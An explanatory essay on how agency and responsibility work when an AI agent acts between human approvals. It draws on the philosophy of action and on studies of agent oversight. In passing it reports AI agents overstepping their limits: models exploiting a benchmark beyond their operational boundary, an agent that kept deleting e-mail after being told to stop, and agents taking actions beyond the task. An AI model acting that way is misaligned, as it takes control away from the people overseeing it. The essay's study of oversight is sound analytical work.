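# When an AI agent acts for you: agency and delegation between human approvals

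## What it means to act through an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers. An agent can search files, run programs, fill in forms, send messages and make payments. Programmers adopted agents first. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls the company sampled from its customers' traffic.

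Someone who hands a task to an AI agent usually stops watching for a while. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of work between stops lasted about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026 one stretch in a thousand ran past 45 minutes. During such a stretch, the agent makes choices that nobody approves individually. These choices raise two old questions, one from philosophy about when a person acts through something or someone else, and one from law about when one person's act binds another.

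### A session of forty steps

Suppose Dana organises workshops for her employer, and an AI agent has access to her calendar, her e-mail and the company card. On Monday she tells the agent to move Thursday's workshop to somewhere that holds sixty people and to let everyone who is coming know.

The AI agent takes forty steps. The first sixteen only gather information, such as the guest list and the web pages of a dozen venues. At step 17 it chooses a hall across the river instead of a lecture theatre that costs more but is nearer the station. At step 22 it stops and asks Dana to approve a $300 deposit for the hall, and she presses yes. It then cancels the old room. At step 27 it cancels the lunch because the caterer does not deliver across the river. At step 33 it replies to a speaker who had asked for a later start and agrees to half past ten. At step 39 it shows Dana an announcement to fifty-eight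 guests, and she reads it and presses yes. Step 40 updates the calendar.

Dana approved two steps. Which of the other thirty-eight did she do?

Dana clearly moved the workshop, and moving it consisted mostly of steps she never saw, so it is hard to believe that none of those steps were hers. It is nearly as hard to believe that all of them were. If a guest asks why she turned down the lunch, "I didn't" sounds like an honest answer. The sixteen look-ups seem about as much hers as the results of a search she had typed herself. The choice of hall is harder to classify, because she approved a payment to the hall, but the prompt showed a name and an amount, and the lecture theatre never came up. Nothing she wrote mentioned lunch or the starting time.

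### Principals, delegation and gates

Dana is the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf something is done. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a proposal about letting software operate people's online accounts, argues that she remains the principal because she can withdraw her permission, the software gains no powers that she lacked, and it represents her without replacing her as the party to the contract. These conditions settle who holds the account, but they do not yet show that whatever the software does is something Dana does.

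Delegation means handing a task to another with some choice about how to do it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue in *Babysitting AI Agents* that users give AI agents this choice whether they want to or not, because they give instructions in ordinary language and leave most of the "how" unsaid. Specifying every step would leave the user doing most of the work. The researchers searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and identified 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected. They acknowledge that Reddit posts cannot show how common this is. Their follow-up study of 73 experienced users is more telling, because the participants considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice.

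Authorisation is the principal's grant of power to act for her within limits. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classifies behaviour outside those limits as a violation of authority and applies a separate measure, "agency loss", only to behaviour inside them. Cancelling the lunch could be inside or outside the limits, because nobody wrote down whether Dana's instruction covered it.

An approval gate is a point at which an AI agent must wait for a person to say yes or no. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangements. Some systems pause before every potentially consequential action. Others act first and show the result before continuing, so a "no" can prevent the next step but may not undo the last one. Others run freely and stop only at a warning sign, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation. Agents also stop for reasons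 other than approval. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent), while requests for approval or confirmation made up only 11 per cent.

Continuous control means adjusting an action throughout in response to how it is going, as a cyclist does to stay upright. In Dana's session, the AI agent revised its plan after seeing the result of each step, but Dana adjusted nothing between her two approvals. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of guidance may require less of her, perhaps only that she was ready and able to step in.

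### From operator to observer

A user can steer every movement an agent makes, none of them, or anything in between. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides this range into five levels according to the user's role. The right-hand column applies each level to Dana's workshop.

| Level | User's role | What the user can do | The workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
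| 1 | Operator | Plans and decides; calls on the AI agent for help | Dana compares venues and asks for a summary of two contracts |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; can take over at any time | Dana rings the caterer while the AI agent drafts the announcement |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback; can pause the work but may be unable to take it over | The AI agent asks Dana what matters to her in a venue |
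| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the AI agent meets an obstacle or needs a sign-off | Dana presses yes twice |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log; can switch everything off | Dana learns that evening that the workshop has moved |

Approving is the user's main job only at level 4, one level below the point where the user can only switch the agent off. In the essay's example, an AI agent is writing a research report. At level 3, the agent consults the user with an open question about what the report should look like, whereas at level 4 the user accepts or rejects a format the agent has already selected. Dana's first approval was of the level 4 kind, because Dana was approving a hall five steps after the comparison that produced it had ended.

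There is a further difficulty with gates, which the essay raises as an open problem: it is hard for an AI agent to determine reliably which actions are consequential enough to need approval. No prompt appeared at step 27 because something in the software or its settings had classed cancelling a lunch as minor. So the protection that a gate gives Dana depends partly on a judgement that she did not make. (Users who stop reading the prompts are another problem.)

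The essay treats autonomy as the designer's decision, separate from how capable the system is. The same AI agent with the same tools could have run Dana's errand at any of the five levels. If that is right, whose act step 27 was must depend partly on how someone set up the agent. A single scale of autonomy may also be too simple. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved, how far the AI should lead and who should make consequential decisions. Dana might be happy to do none of the work and still want to make the final decision on every cancellation.

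### Whose act, whose fault, whose bill

Attribution concerns whose action something was, moral responsibility concerns who is to blame for it, and liability concerns who must pay for it. These questions are easy to confuse because the answer to all three is usually the same person.

Even when Dana approves a step, it isn't puzzling that one party acts, another is to blame and a third bears the cost. Dana pressed yes to the deposit, so she paid it. Suppose the hall turns out to have forty seats and its owner had knowingly advertised sixty. The owner is to blame for the wasted booking. The employer bears the cost, at least until it recovers the money from the owner, because the deposit came from the employer's card under a contract in the employer's name.

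The puzzle at step 27 is whether to attribute the cancellation to Dana. The caterer can send an invoice for late cancellation without any theory of action. Dana may deserve some blame for never mentioning lunch, and the developer some for letting a cancellation through without a prompt. But assigning blame doesn't settle whether Dana cancelled the lunch, because people are sometimes to blame for what others do and sometimes not to blame for what they do themselves.

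Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that even a complete log of a session is only evidence, and that accountability also requires someone with the standing to question an act and demand a correction. They examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers. Forty clearly described how the system uses tools and 37 described monitoring records, but only six made clear where the checkpoints are, two how to recover from a wrong action, and one how an affected person could contest it. They chose documents rich in technical detail, and some controls may exist that nobody has published, so the figures measure only what outsiders can see.

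Shi and DiFranzo also observe that delegation can affect people other than the person who delegates. The caterer never gave the AI agent permission to do anything. A rule about compensating caterers has to work whatever philosophers decide about Dana, which is a good practical reason not to wait for their decision before making the rule.

### Behaviour caused in the right way

The most widely accepted account of intentional action is the causal theory, also known as the standard story. Donald Davidson pioneered its modern form in the 1960s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates it with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there, which makes sense of his going. But he might also want a cream soda and believe that Gus sells it, which would make sense of his going equally well. According to Davidson, the haircut is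 his actual reason because that want and that belief caused him to go. Later versions place an intention between the reasons and the movement, since someone who wants clean teeth won't go to the dentist until they intend to. An action, then, is behaviour that an intention both makes sense of and causes in the right way.

Davidson himself showed why the words "in the right way" are needed. A climber wants to get rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His desire and belief fit the movement and cause it, but he does not let go intentionally. One proposed fix requires behaviour to be sensitive to circumstances. The climber fails this test because his hands would have opened in the same way if the rope had been sticky. Another proposed fix requires the result to come about roughly as planned.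 This rules out the case of a gunman whose shot misses his victim but stampedes wild pigs, which trample the man to death.

Both repairs work much less well when another chooser comes between the person and the outcome. The AI agent's behaviour was highly sensitive to circumstances, since it would have kept the lunch if the caterer had delivered across the river. Step 27 therefore passes the test that the climber fails, but the sensitivity belongs to the AI agent, and it serves Dana's purposes only so far as the software has estimated them correctly. The planning test gives no clear result. The pigs depart from the gunman's plan, whereas Dana's plan left lunch open and the AI agent filled in that detail.

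Dana's typing led to all thirty-eight steps, but that alone doesn't seem enough to make them all her actions. The argument that it does starts from Davidson's example of someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. For Davidson, these are three descriptions of one action, which is intentional only under the first two. Joel Feinberg called this stretching of an act to include its consequences the accordion effect. Applied to Dana, it means that by typing she also cancelled the lunch, though not intentionally. By the same reasoning, a manager would personally have done everything her staff did as a result of her instructions, including their blunders, and few people would describe an office that way. We ordinarily stop extending an act, or at least hesitate to, when a consequence depends on somebody else's choice. Whether Dana did all thirty-eight steps therefore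 depends largely on whether an AI agent chooses in a sense that matters.

### A modest sense of "agent"

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, offer a way to approach this without first settling what minds are. Joyce Chai is a computer scientist and Peter Railton a philosopher, both at the University of Michigan. They break agency down into seven capacities, each a matter of degree:

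- representation of the environment, of the system's own state and of the behaviours open to it
- goal-directedness
- expectation, meaning the assignment of expected values to those behaviours
- decision-making
- planning and self-monitoring
- learning from the gap between what the system expected and what happened
- autonomy, the exercise of the other six without outside control

A sponge larva that swims towards the light has a little agency, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, while a grain of sand in a current has none. Dana's AI agent has a fair amount. It represented the venues, ranked them, picked one and kept a plan going over forty steps, forming sub-goals such as cancelling the lunch. But it lacked an end of its own. Chai and Railton note that for now humans mostly specify the goals, and the system is free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans.

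The AI agent is an agent in the modest sense that it selects the means to an end someone else has given it, which a telephone does not do. It is a separate question whether this makes it more than an instrument, meaning something a person acts through that has no share in authoring the act.

Researchers also disagree about whether AI agents have intentions in the sense that the causal theory needs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and applies the word to both humans and AI. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a philosophical paper on language models, denies that coherent sequences of actions are evidence of intentions inside the system, because agency in the relevant sense requires commitments for which one can be held to account. Chai and Railton think regulation need not wait for an answer, because the law could treat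 AI agents much as it treats corporations, which pursue goals and pay fines without having a unified psyche.

### Carrying out or replacing

Dana's session can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the AI agent carries out her agency. *Asymmetric Communication* defends this view in general terms, arguing that humans set the objective, the constraints and the stopping conditions, and the system selects operations within them. It applies the view even to a case in which models pursuing a narrow benchmark objective chained together exploits that nobody had foreseen and crossed their operational boundary before human monitors intervened. It calls this "unsupervised execution, not autonomy", because people had set the goal and people answered for the breach.

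The weak point is the step from being accountable for an action to having done it. An employer may answer for a clerk's mistake without having made it. Not everyone agrees, either, that accountability stays with the person who delegates. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as including the transfer of responsibility and accountability. The claim that humans set the goals is stronger, but it shows only that the goal was Dana's. Human employees also work towards goals and within limits that others have set, and their choices along the way remain their own.

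On the other reading, the AI agent's choices replace the principal's. *The Interposition Problem* (Valente, 2026) describes a user who tells an AI agent to handle an inbox for the week. The agent then sends a reply committing the user to a meeting or a financial arrangement. The user authorised the agent but did not make that decision. The same is true of step 33, in which a speaker got a later start. An agent can replace the principal's choices in this way without being disloyal. The principal-agent problem in economics arises when whoever does the work has different motives from whoever assigned it, but Dana's AI agent had no visible aim except to get her workshop moved.

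Valente would reserve certain decisions for the human, based on how reversible they are, how much is at stake, how far they express who the person is, and whether there is time for review. These are sensible grounds for requiring human approval. They are less convincing as a test of authorship, because the stakes of an act don't determine whose act it is. Such a test may also be too demanding. People do many things without deciding each detail, and if only individually considered decisions counted as authored, Dana would hardly count as the author of her own typing.

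The readings differ most over the lunch. On one reading, Dana cancelled it through the AI agent without meaning to. On the other, she set in motion something that cancelled it for her. The same reading need not apply to the whole session, so the sixteen look-ups could be her own actions even if the half-past-ten start was not.

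## How a driver who does nothing can still be in control

If an act were Dana's only while she was steering it, none of the thirty-eight unapproved steps would be hers. A short example in Harry Frankfurt's 1978 paper *The Problem of Action* suggests that this standard is too strict even for someone driving an ordinary car.

### The coasting driver

A car rolls downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt held that the car still moves under the driver's guidance if he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and "in a position to do so more or less effectively". Guidance therefore depends on what he would do if the car began to drift, even if he never needs to do it.

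In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013), the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci explains why guidance has to be passive in this way. If an action is a movement that someone controls, and controlling it is a further action, then that action must be controlled too, and the definition is circular.

Frankfurt proposed guidance as an alternative to the causal theory, which implies that an action and a mere happening could be exactly alike while they occur and differ only in what caused them. He found this implausible, and *The Coast is Not Clear* (Carter 2023), a paper for a seminar taught by Frankfurt's critic Alfred Mele, explains one of Frankfurt's reasons. If the causal theory were true, a man who knows he is in the middle of doing something would have to know it from how the movement began, not from his awareness of what is happening now. Frankfurt accepted that actions have causes but denied that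 a particular kind of cause makes them actions.

Mechanisms, as well as people, can be ready to correct a movement. Frankfurt called behaviour purposive when some mechanism stands ready to compensate for disturbances. A pupil widening as the light fades is purposive in this sense, but the person does not guide it. Behaviour is a person's action only if the person guides it. The AI agent's sensitivity to circumstances therefore makes Dana's session purposive, but it does not make the guidance hers.

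Di Nucci thinks guidance explains the cases that trouble the causal theory. The nervous climber and the gunman with the pigs have both lost control of what happens. Di Nucci argues that requiring the result to match the gunman's plan doesn't help, because someone can always invent an accident to fit a more detailed plan. For example, if the bullet is supposed to hit the victim in the chest, it hits a bullet-proof vest and knocks the victim onto a knife. He also describes a case in which nothing departs from the plan: Ian shoots at Jen, and an invisible superhero seizes the bullet and steers it exactly where Ian had aimed. Di Nucci concludes that the superhero killed Jen and Ian did not. This case is awkward for Dana, because an AI agent that steers her errand to exactly the result she wanted looks more like the superhero than like gravity.

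### Does the driver need an intention to coast?

Mele objected in 1997 that the driver could not be satisfied with the car's speed unless he wanted or intended something about its motion. This desire or intention plausibly causes the coasting, and if it does, the guidance account amounts to the causal theory.

Di Nucci answers that Mele has shown only that the driver might have an intention to coast, whereas the objection needs him to have one. Perhaps the driver just intends to get home, and he lets the coasting continue because it doesn't interfere with that. He has no intention to avoid coasting, but lacking an intention is not a mental state, so it cannot be the cause Mele needs. Di Nucci supports this with an argument by Carolina Sartorio about omissions. She argues that when a bystander fails to jump in and save a drowning child, the best explanation is that he never formed the intention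 to jump in, and that any intention he formed to stay on the bank explains less.

The reply rules out an intention to coast, but not the intention to get home, which seems to matter. Without an aim like that, no change in the car's course would need correcting. Guidance probably depends more on the driver's intentions than Frankfurt hoped. This is a fairly good result for Dana, because she didn't have to intend the choice of the hall across the river, or even know about the hall, as long as she had an aim that the choice could fail to serve.

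Mele also attacked Frankfurt's two conditions directly. In one variation, a demon would paralyse the driver if he ever tried to intervene. He never tries, and he still seems to be coasting, although he was never in a position to do anything else. In another, a reckless driver has resolved to keep coasting whatever happens, so he isn't prepared to intervene, yet he too seems to be coasting. Carter replies to the reckless case that being "prepared" can mean wanting or intending to step in if necessary (the thick sense) or only being able to (the thin sense). The reckless driver is prepared in the thin sense, since he would brake if he saw his family standing across the road.

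The thin sense makes Frankfurt's first condition nearly redundant, because the second already covers ability. It would also be far too weak for supervising an AI agent, because someone who has a stop button but has resolved never to look at the screen would satisfy it without being able to intervene in practice.

Carter responds to the demon case by rejecting all cases of that type, which won't persuade anyone who finds them convincing. The equivalent for Dana is a disconnected stop button that she never presses. If Mele is right, the steps could still be hers, provided her intentions caused them in the right way. The caterer would have good reason to object to the disconnected button whether or not Mele is right.

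### Why a veto is not enough

A driving instructor sits beside her pupil and has her own brake. She is ready and able to intervene, but if the lesson goes smoothly, nobody thinks she drove the car. Similarly, being able to stop a colleague's report at any point doesn't make a supervisor its author. If guidance were sufficient for action, the instructor would have driven the car and the supervisor would have written the report.

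Di Nucci accepts more of this than most people would. He considers a version in which Ian's bullet stays on course and the superhero only stands by, and suggests that both may have guidance and so both kill Jen. A footnote to *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* treats another of Frankfurt's characters the same way. Black is ready to take over Jones's brain if Jones decides against killing Smith, but Jones kills Smith unprompted. Di Nucci thinks Black participates even then, because he kept the ability to intervene. Much of the appeal of these verdicts comes from blame, and Di Nucci supports his view by mentioning that the superhero could easily have saved Jen. The appeal disappears when the work is harmless, as when a pupil parks the car and no one credits the instructor.

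Gravity doesn't steer the car toward a destination, so if the driver doesn't correct its course, nobody will. Whether the car stays on the road therefore depends on his judgement that the course is fine. The pupil, by contrast, constantly makes corrections, and the instructor's inaction shows only that she saw no need to override them. Dana's AI agent is like the pupil in this respect.

So control requires more than the power of veto. Anyone walking past Dana's desk could shut the laptop, so the step must also serve an aim of hers and occur because she set that aim, which restores part of the causal theory. She also needs some ability to redirect the AI agent, as the driver can turn the wheel, because a bare "no" leaves the agent to decide what to try next. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on people's interaction with language models, makes the related point that keeping the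 final choice over whether to use an AI's output does not by itself establish control over the resulting action. Finally, her silence has to express some view of the step. The driver lets the car roll because he can see the road, but if Dana was in a meeting at step 27, her silence expressed no view about lunch.

If the AI agent's choices count as someone else's rather than Dana's, even these additions only make Dana a good supervisor, like a manager who sets a task, watches the work contentedly and redirects it at will.

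### Noticing, understanding and stopping

Frankfurt's conditions are still useful as a minimum. Someone overseeing an AI agent is ready and able to intervene only if she notices a wrong step in time, understands what she sees, and has a working way to stop the agent.

Noticing is hard partly because of the waits. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) points out that many are brief and unpredictable, whereas tools for overseeing agents generally assume a user with the time and motivation to sit down and inspect. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) could follow an agent's displayed reasoning, but several skipped it or gave up because it took too much time or attention.

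Someone can also watch every step and misunderstand it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. The best evidence comes from *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In that study, an AI agent spoke for people in a group chat after they had marked some personal facts as private. In one condition, people approved or edited every message before it went out, but only 62 per cent of them recognised that the messages contained facts they had marked.

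An attempt to stop an automated system can fail because the software keeps running. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes an agent that kept deleting a researcher's e-mail after she told it to stop. An attempt can also fail because the person no longer knows what to do. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) concludes from the Three Mile Island accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447 that operators relieved of direct control by automation may be unable to work out what is happening and take over when the equipment fails.

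### Seconds per step and seconds to react

Speed decides much of this, and a worked example shows how. All the numbers are invented. Dana's AI agent takes 4 seconds per step, and each step appears on her screen as it begins and takes effect as it ends. If she is watching, she needs 3 seconds to notice a wrong step, 10 to understand it and 1 to press stop:

$$R = 3 + 10 + 1 = 14 \text{ seconds}$$

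Steps finish at 4, 8 and 12 seconds. By the time her stop arrives, the wrong step and two more have taken effect, and the stop interrupts the next one.

Whether this matters depends on *W*, the time between when the step appears and when its effect becomes permanent. Dana can prevent the harm from an irreversible step only if *R* is less than *W*. If the step is reversible, she also needs time to undo it before *W* runs out, say a minute per step. Suppose the hall takes provisional bookings that she can cancel free for three hours, but the caterer gives her slot to another customer as soon as a cancellation arrives. Suppose Dana also sometimes works in another window and checks back only every two minutes. Noticing a step can then take her 120 seconds, which raises *R* to 131.

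| Wrong step | Dana's attention | *R* | *W* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional booking | Watching | 14 s | 3 hours | She undoes three steps in about three minutes |
| Provisional booking | Looks every two minutes | Up to 131 s | 3 hours | She may have 32 steps to undo, but has time |
| Cancelled lunch, sent at once | Watching | 14 s | 4 s | She is 10 seconds late |
| Cancelled lunch, held for 20 s | Watching | 14 s | 24 s | She stops it with 10 seconds to spare |
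| Cancelled lunch, held for 20 s | Looks every two minutes | Up to 131 s | 24 s | She stops it only if she happens to look early |

So an AI agent can work several times faster than its overseer and still leave her in control of the reversible steps, though she may have a lot to clean up. Paying more attention wouldn't give her control of the unheld cancellation, because even if she noticed it instantly, it would finish before she understood it.

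At an approval gate, Dana can make *W* as long as she likes. The gate ensures that she notices the action and can stop it, but she still needs ten seconds to understand it and may press yes after two.

### The control paradox

Di Nucci later named a common reaction to such arrangements in *The Control Paradox* (2020). He observes that people often introduce new technology to improve their control over a task, then fear that it is taking control away from them. According to The Living Library, he extends the idea to politics, where voters delegate power to representatives to get better government and end up feeling disempowered.

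The paradox is less puzzling if we distinguish control of an outcome from control of the steps that lead to it. Dana wanted sixty people in a suitable room on Thursday, and the AI agent made that more likely, but in exchange she gave up control of the steps. She can therefore be right both to think she has gained control and to feel she has lost it.

A survey of 153 chatbot users in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) fits this pattern. Average satisfaction was 4.22, but average perceived control was only 3.33, and the two were moderately correlated (0.32). Perceived control may also depend on who starts the delegation. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people perceived more control when they chose to hand over a task than when the system took the initiative. Both can happen with an AI agent, as when Dana handed over the workshop and the agent took on the lunch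 on its own initiative.

### How automation changes the feeling of control

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling events through one's own actions. Psychologists can study it by asking people about it directly or by using an effect called intentional binding. People who deliberately cause something tend to judge the time between their act and its effect as shorter than it was.

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used both methods with a simulated autopilot. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, supervised a plane on a fixed route. When another aircraft got in the way, the plane needed a new heading. In the least automated condition, the participant chose the heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. Across the other three conditions,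 the computer took over the choice, then the setting as well, and finally the button, so that the participant only watched. After each trial, participants estimated the delay (actually 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds) between the heading being engaged and a message reporting success or failure. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

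The estimated delays grew longer and the ratings fell with each increase in automation. Participants pressed the same final button in three of the conditions, and comparing these is the most telling. When the computer had already chosen and set the heading, participants who pressed the button were approving a finished decision, much as Dana approved the deposit, and they felt less responsible for the result than when they had chosen the heading themselves.

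Thirteen people is a small sample, and the delay estimates did not shift reliably at the shortest interval. Researchers also dispute what binding measures, though the ratings don't depend on the outcome. *Forced Yet Free* (2026) cites several sceptical papers, including one that argues the effect comes from causation rather than intentional action.

The newest experiments separate the feeling of agency from the judgement of it. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two studies. In the second, participants pressed a key, a synthetic voice announced "left" or "right", and a ghost on the screen moved that way to win or lose points. Participants used the arrow keys to choose a direction, which the computer repeated, or the space bar to have the computer pick one at random. Data from 47 people showed binding between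 the key press and the voice but none between the voice and the ghost's movement, and choosing the direction made no difference to either. Yet when asked who had caused the movement, participants mostly credited themselves if they had chosen the direction and mostly didn't if the computer had.

Their considered judgements followed the facts better than their immediate feelings did. A ghost that moves within about a second is very different from a forty-step errand, but if the same pattern held, Dana would accept that she moved the workshop and deny that she cancelled the lunch. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, distinguishes the experience of deciding from the experience of acting and of affecting the outcome. Dana may have had a strong sense of deciding to move the workshop but very little sense of doing it.

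Studies of AI systems mostly find the same decline. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a 2026 experiment in which 300 people read about a legal decision, average sense of control fell from 5.07 to 3.94 to 3.32 out of 7 as the AI's part grew. But the scenarios described people with less and less authority, so participants may have done little more than report what they had read. Zhang and colleagues found an exception. Participants who had to approve a message only when a separate model detected sensitive information in it reported more control than those who approved every message. The researchers suggest that constant requests tire people and shift responsibility onto them without supporting them.

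### Feeling in control and being in control

*Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) notes that people can feel in control when they are not, and can fail to feel in control when they play a central part in causing what happens. Experiments with AI agents now show both effects.

Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action and blocked about 60 per cent of the excess ones. A second decided only on the actions that a screening model passed to them, and blocked about 54 per cent. A third wrote rules in advance, setting each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and blocked about 40 per cent. All three groups rated their control highly, and the rule-writers' ratings did not differ reliably from those of either other group.

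Blocking is an imperfect measure of control, because a person who approves $12 of travel insurance nobody asked for may want it. But 12 people out of 34, while approving every action individually, let the agent read private messages that the task didn't require, which is harder to explain that way. Either way, a designer who looked only at the ratings would have missed the difference in what people let the agents do beyond the task.

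*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites through the screen, found the opposite mismatch. People supervising an agent fell for manipulative page designs less often in 14 of 16 tasks, but they felt less in control, and their narrowed attention made them less aware of the manipulation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people whom the agent consulted only about risky messages felt more in control than those who approved everything, and more of them recognised the leaks (68 per cent against 62 per cent). But each group seems to have had about fifty people, so the difference would be about three people.

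Personalised agents could widen the gap between how much control people feel and how much they have. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous theoretical paper, predicts that an AI agent closely fitted to someone's habits will keep their sense of authorship high while making them slower to object, because its choices feel like their own. Such a user would be like a coasting driver who is so pleased with the ride that he has stopped watching the road. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment of its own. Testing it would require timing people's interventions as well as asking them how much control they feel.

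## When a second agent stands between an intention and a movement

Dana's AI agent, like Di Nucci's superhero with the bullet, stands between what someone intends and what happens, and makes choices along the way. Philosophers have analysed this arrangement most carefully for the movement of a single arm.

### An intention that succeeds by accident

In a deviant causal chain, a person's desire or intention causes the result she wanted or intended, but in a way that keeps it from being her intentional action. The simplest example is Davidson's climber, whose murderous thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. Philosophers often call this primary deviance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because the movement isn't an action at all. The gunman whose shot stampedes the pigs is a case of secondary deviance. He acted when he fired, and the causal theory is wrong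 only in implying that he killed his victim intentionally.

One remedy for primary deviance is the sensitivity condition, which requires the movement to respond to the particular content of the intention behind it. In his 1989 book *Natural Agency*, John Bishop explained this to mean that, over a wide enough range of cases, if the person had intended something different, her body would have moved differently to match. Someone who lowers a rope on purpose meets the condition, since she would have lowered it a foot less if she had intended to. The climber does not meet it, because his hands would have shaken open just the same if he had intended to let the rope out slowly.

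Sensitivity to circumstances, such as the stickiness of a rope, was a problem for Dana because the AI agent was the one responding to them. She can more easily meet the condition that the steps be sensitive to the content of her intention. If she had asked for eighty seats, or for Friday, the AI agent would have chosen a different hall or day. If she had asked it to keep the lunch, it would presumably have looked for another caterer. So if an action required only this kind of sensitivity, Dana could claim most of the thirty-eight steps as her own.

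### The neurophysiologist and the assistant

Christopher Peacocke described the main obstacle in 1979. In his example, a neurophysiologist can read a patient's intentions from her brain. When she intends to raise her arm, he decides to stimulate her efferent nerves, which carry commands to the muscles, in the way needed, and her arm goes up. The movement is highly sensitive to her intention, because if she had intended to clench her fist, he would have stimulated the nerves for that. Peacocke still denied that the patient raised her arm, because he held that people must originate their own actions.

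Bishop thought the problem was that, once the patient has formed her intention, the neurophysiologist alone decides how her body moves, even if he has a general policy of matching her intentions. If Bishop is right, making an AI agent more obedient brings what happens closer to what Dana intends, but it doesn't make the steps any more hers.

Peacocke's own solution was to require that the causal chain behind an action not run through another person's intentions. Aguilar, in *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, objects that this requirement is arbitrary and fits poorly with a theory that otherwise allows causes to run through wires and nerves. Bishop had already supplied a case in which the requirement gives the wrong answer. Some of a patient's nerves are connected only by wires, and an assistant's job is to hold the wires. He does this intentionally, so the chain from her intention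 to her movement runs through his intentional action. Yet it is hard to deny that she raises her arm, since the assistant is doing the job of a piece of nerve.

The assistant doesn't need to know what the patient intends, because the wires carry the signals for a wave and a punch in the same way. He can stop a movement by letting go, but he can't turn a wave into a punch. He is like the driving instructor with her own brake, whose veto did not make her the driver. The neurophysiologist, by contrast, selects which nerves to stimulate, so he could produce a punch whenever he liked.

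### Where the feedback goes

Bishop separated the two cases by asking where information about the movement ends up. Most actions take time, and someone lifting a full glass keeps adjusting her arm according to what she sees and feels, an idea that owes a good deal to Frankfurt's notion of guidance. Bishop added it to the sensitivity condition and presented the result as the "Final Breakthrough" in defining a basic intentional action, meaning one that a person doesn't perform by doing something else first. Raising an arm is the usual example. According to Bishop, a person performs such an action if and only if:

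1. she has a basic intention to do it; and
2. having that intention causes her to produce the behaviour that the action consists of, where
   - the causal mechanism from the intention to the behaviour satisfies the sensitivity condition, and
   - if the mechanism involves feedback, the feedback signal returns to her central mental processes "if to anyone's".

Bishop includes the words "if to anyone's" because some movements are over too quickly for feedback to matter, and the body makes some adjustments using signals that never reach a mind. The wording allows these to count and excludes only an arrangement in which the feedback reaches somebody else's mind and not the agent's own.

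This is the arrangement in the neurophysiologist's case. Only he could learn how the arm is moving and correct it, so the patient has lost control and the movement isn't her action. With the assistant, signals from the patient's arm still reach her brain, and she regulates the movement as usual.

Aguilar argues that this fails once the neurophysiologist passes on what he learns. If he sends information about the arm back to the patient's brain, just as he sent her commands out to the arm, the feedback reaches both of them. The case then seems to satisfy all of Bishop's conditions, but the neurophysiologist still decides how her arm moves. Bishop could reply that a second agent can't carry feedback, but he accepts that the assistant can carry commands, and it is hard to see why a person could carry signals in only one direction. Aguilar adds that insisting on "if to anyone's" doesn't help,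 because the dispute is about whether that clause identifies the right cases.

The objection succeeds against Bishop's wording, though it may also weaken the intuition it relies on. If the patient feels her arm rising too fast and intends to slow it, and the neurophysiologist slows it at once, she seems to be regulating the movement with his help. The only complaint left is that he could have done something else. Feedback seems to matter because of what its recipient can do with it, since a patient who could feel her arm rise but not affect it would only be a spectator.

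Another of Aguilar's cases involves no second agent. A woman tries to control her arm by watching it, but an arrangement of mirrors and fake images shows her something else. She keeps correcting her movement in response to the images, and her arm happens to go exactly where she intended. Her intention caused the movement, the mechanism is sensitive, and the feedback reaches her mind, but the movement matches her intention only by accident. T. I. Nielsen created a similar situation in a 1963 experiment, in which people unknowingly watched someone else's hand move in exact agreement with their own and strongly believed that it was theirs. Bishop could add that the feedback must come from the movement itself, but Aguilar warns that spelling this out leads to well-known problems in epistemology about luck and about what a signal carries information about.

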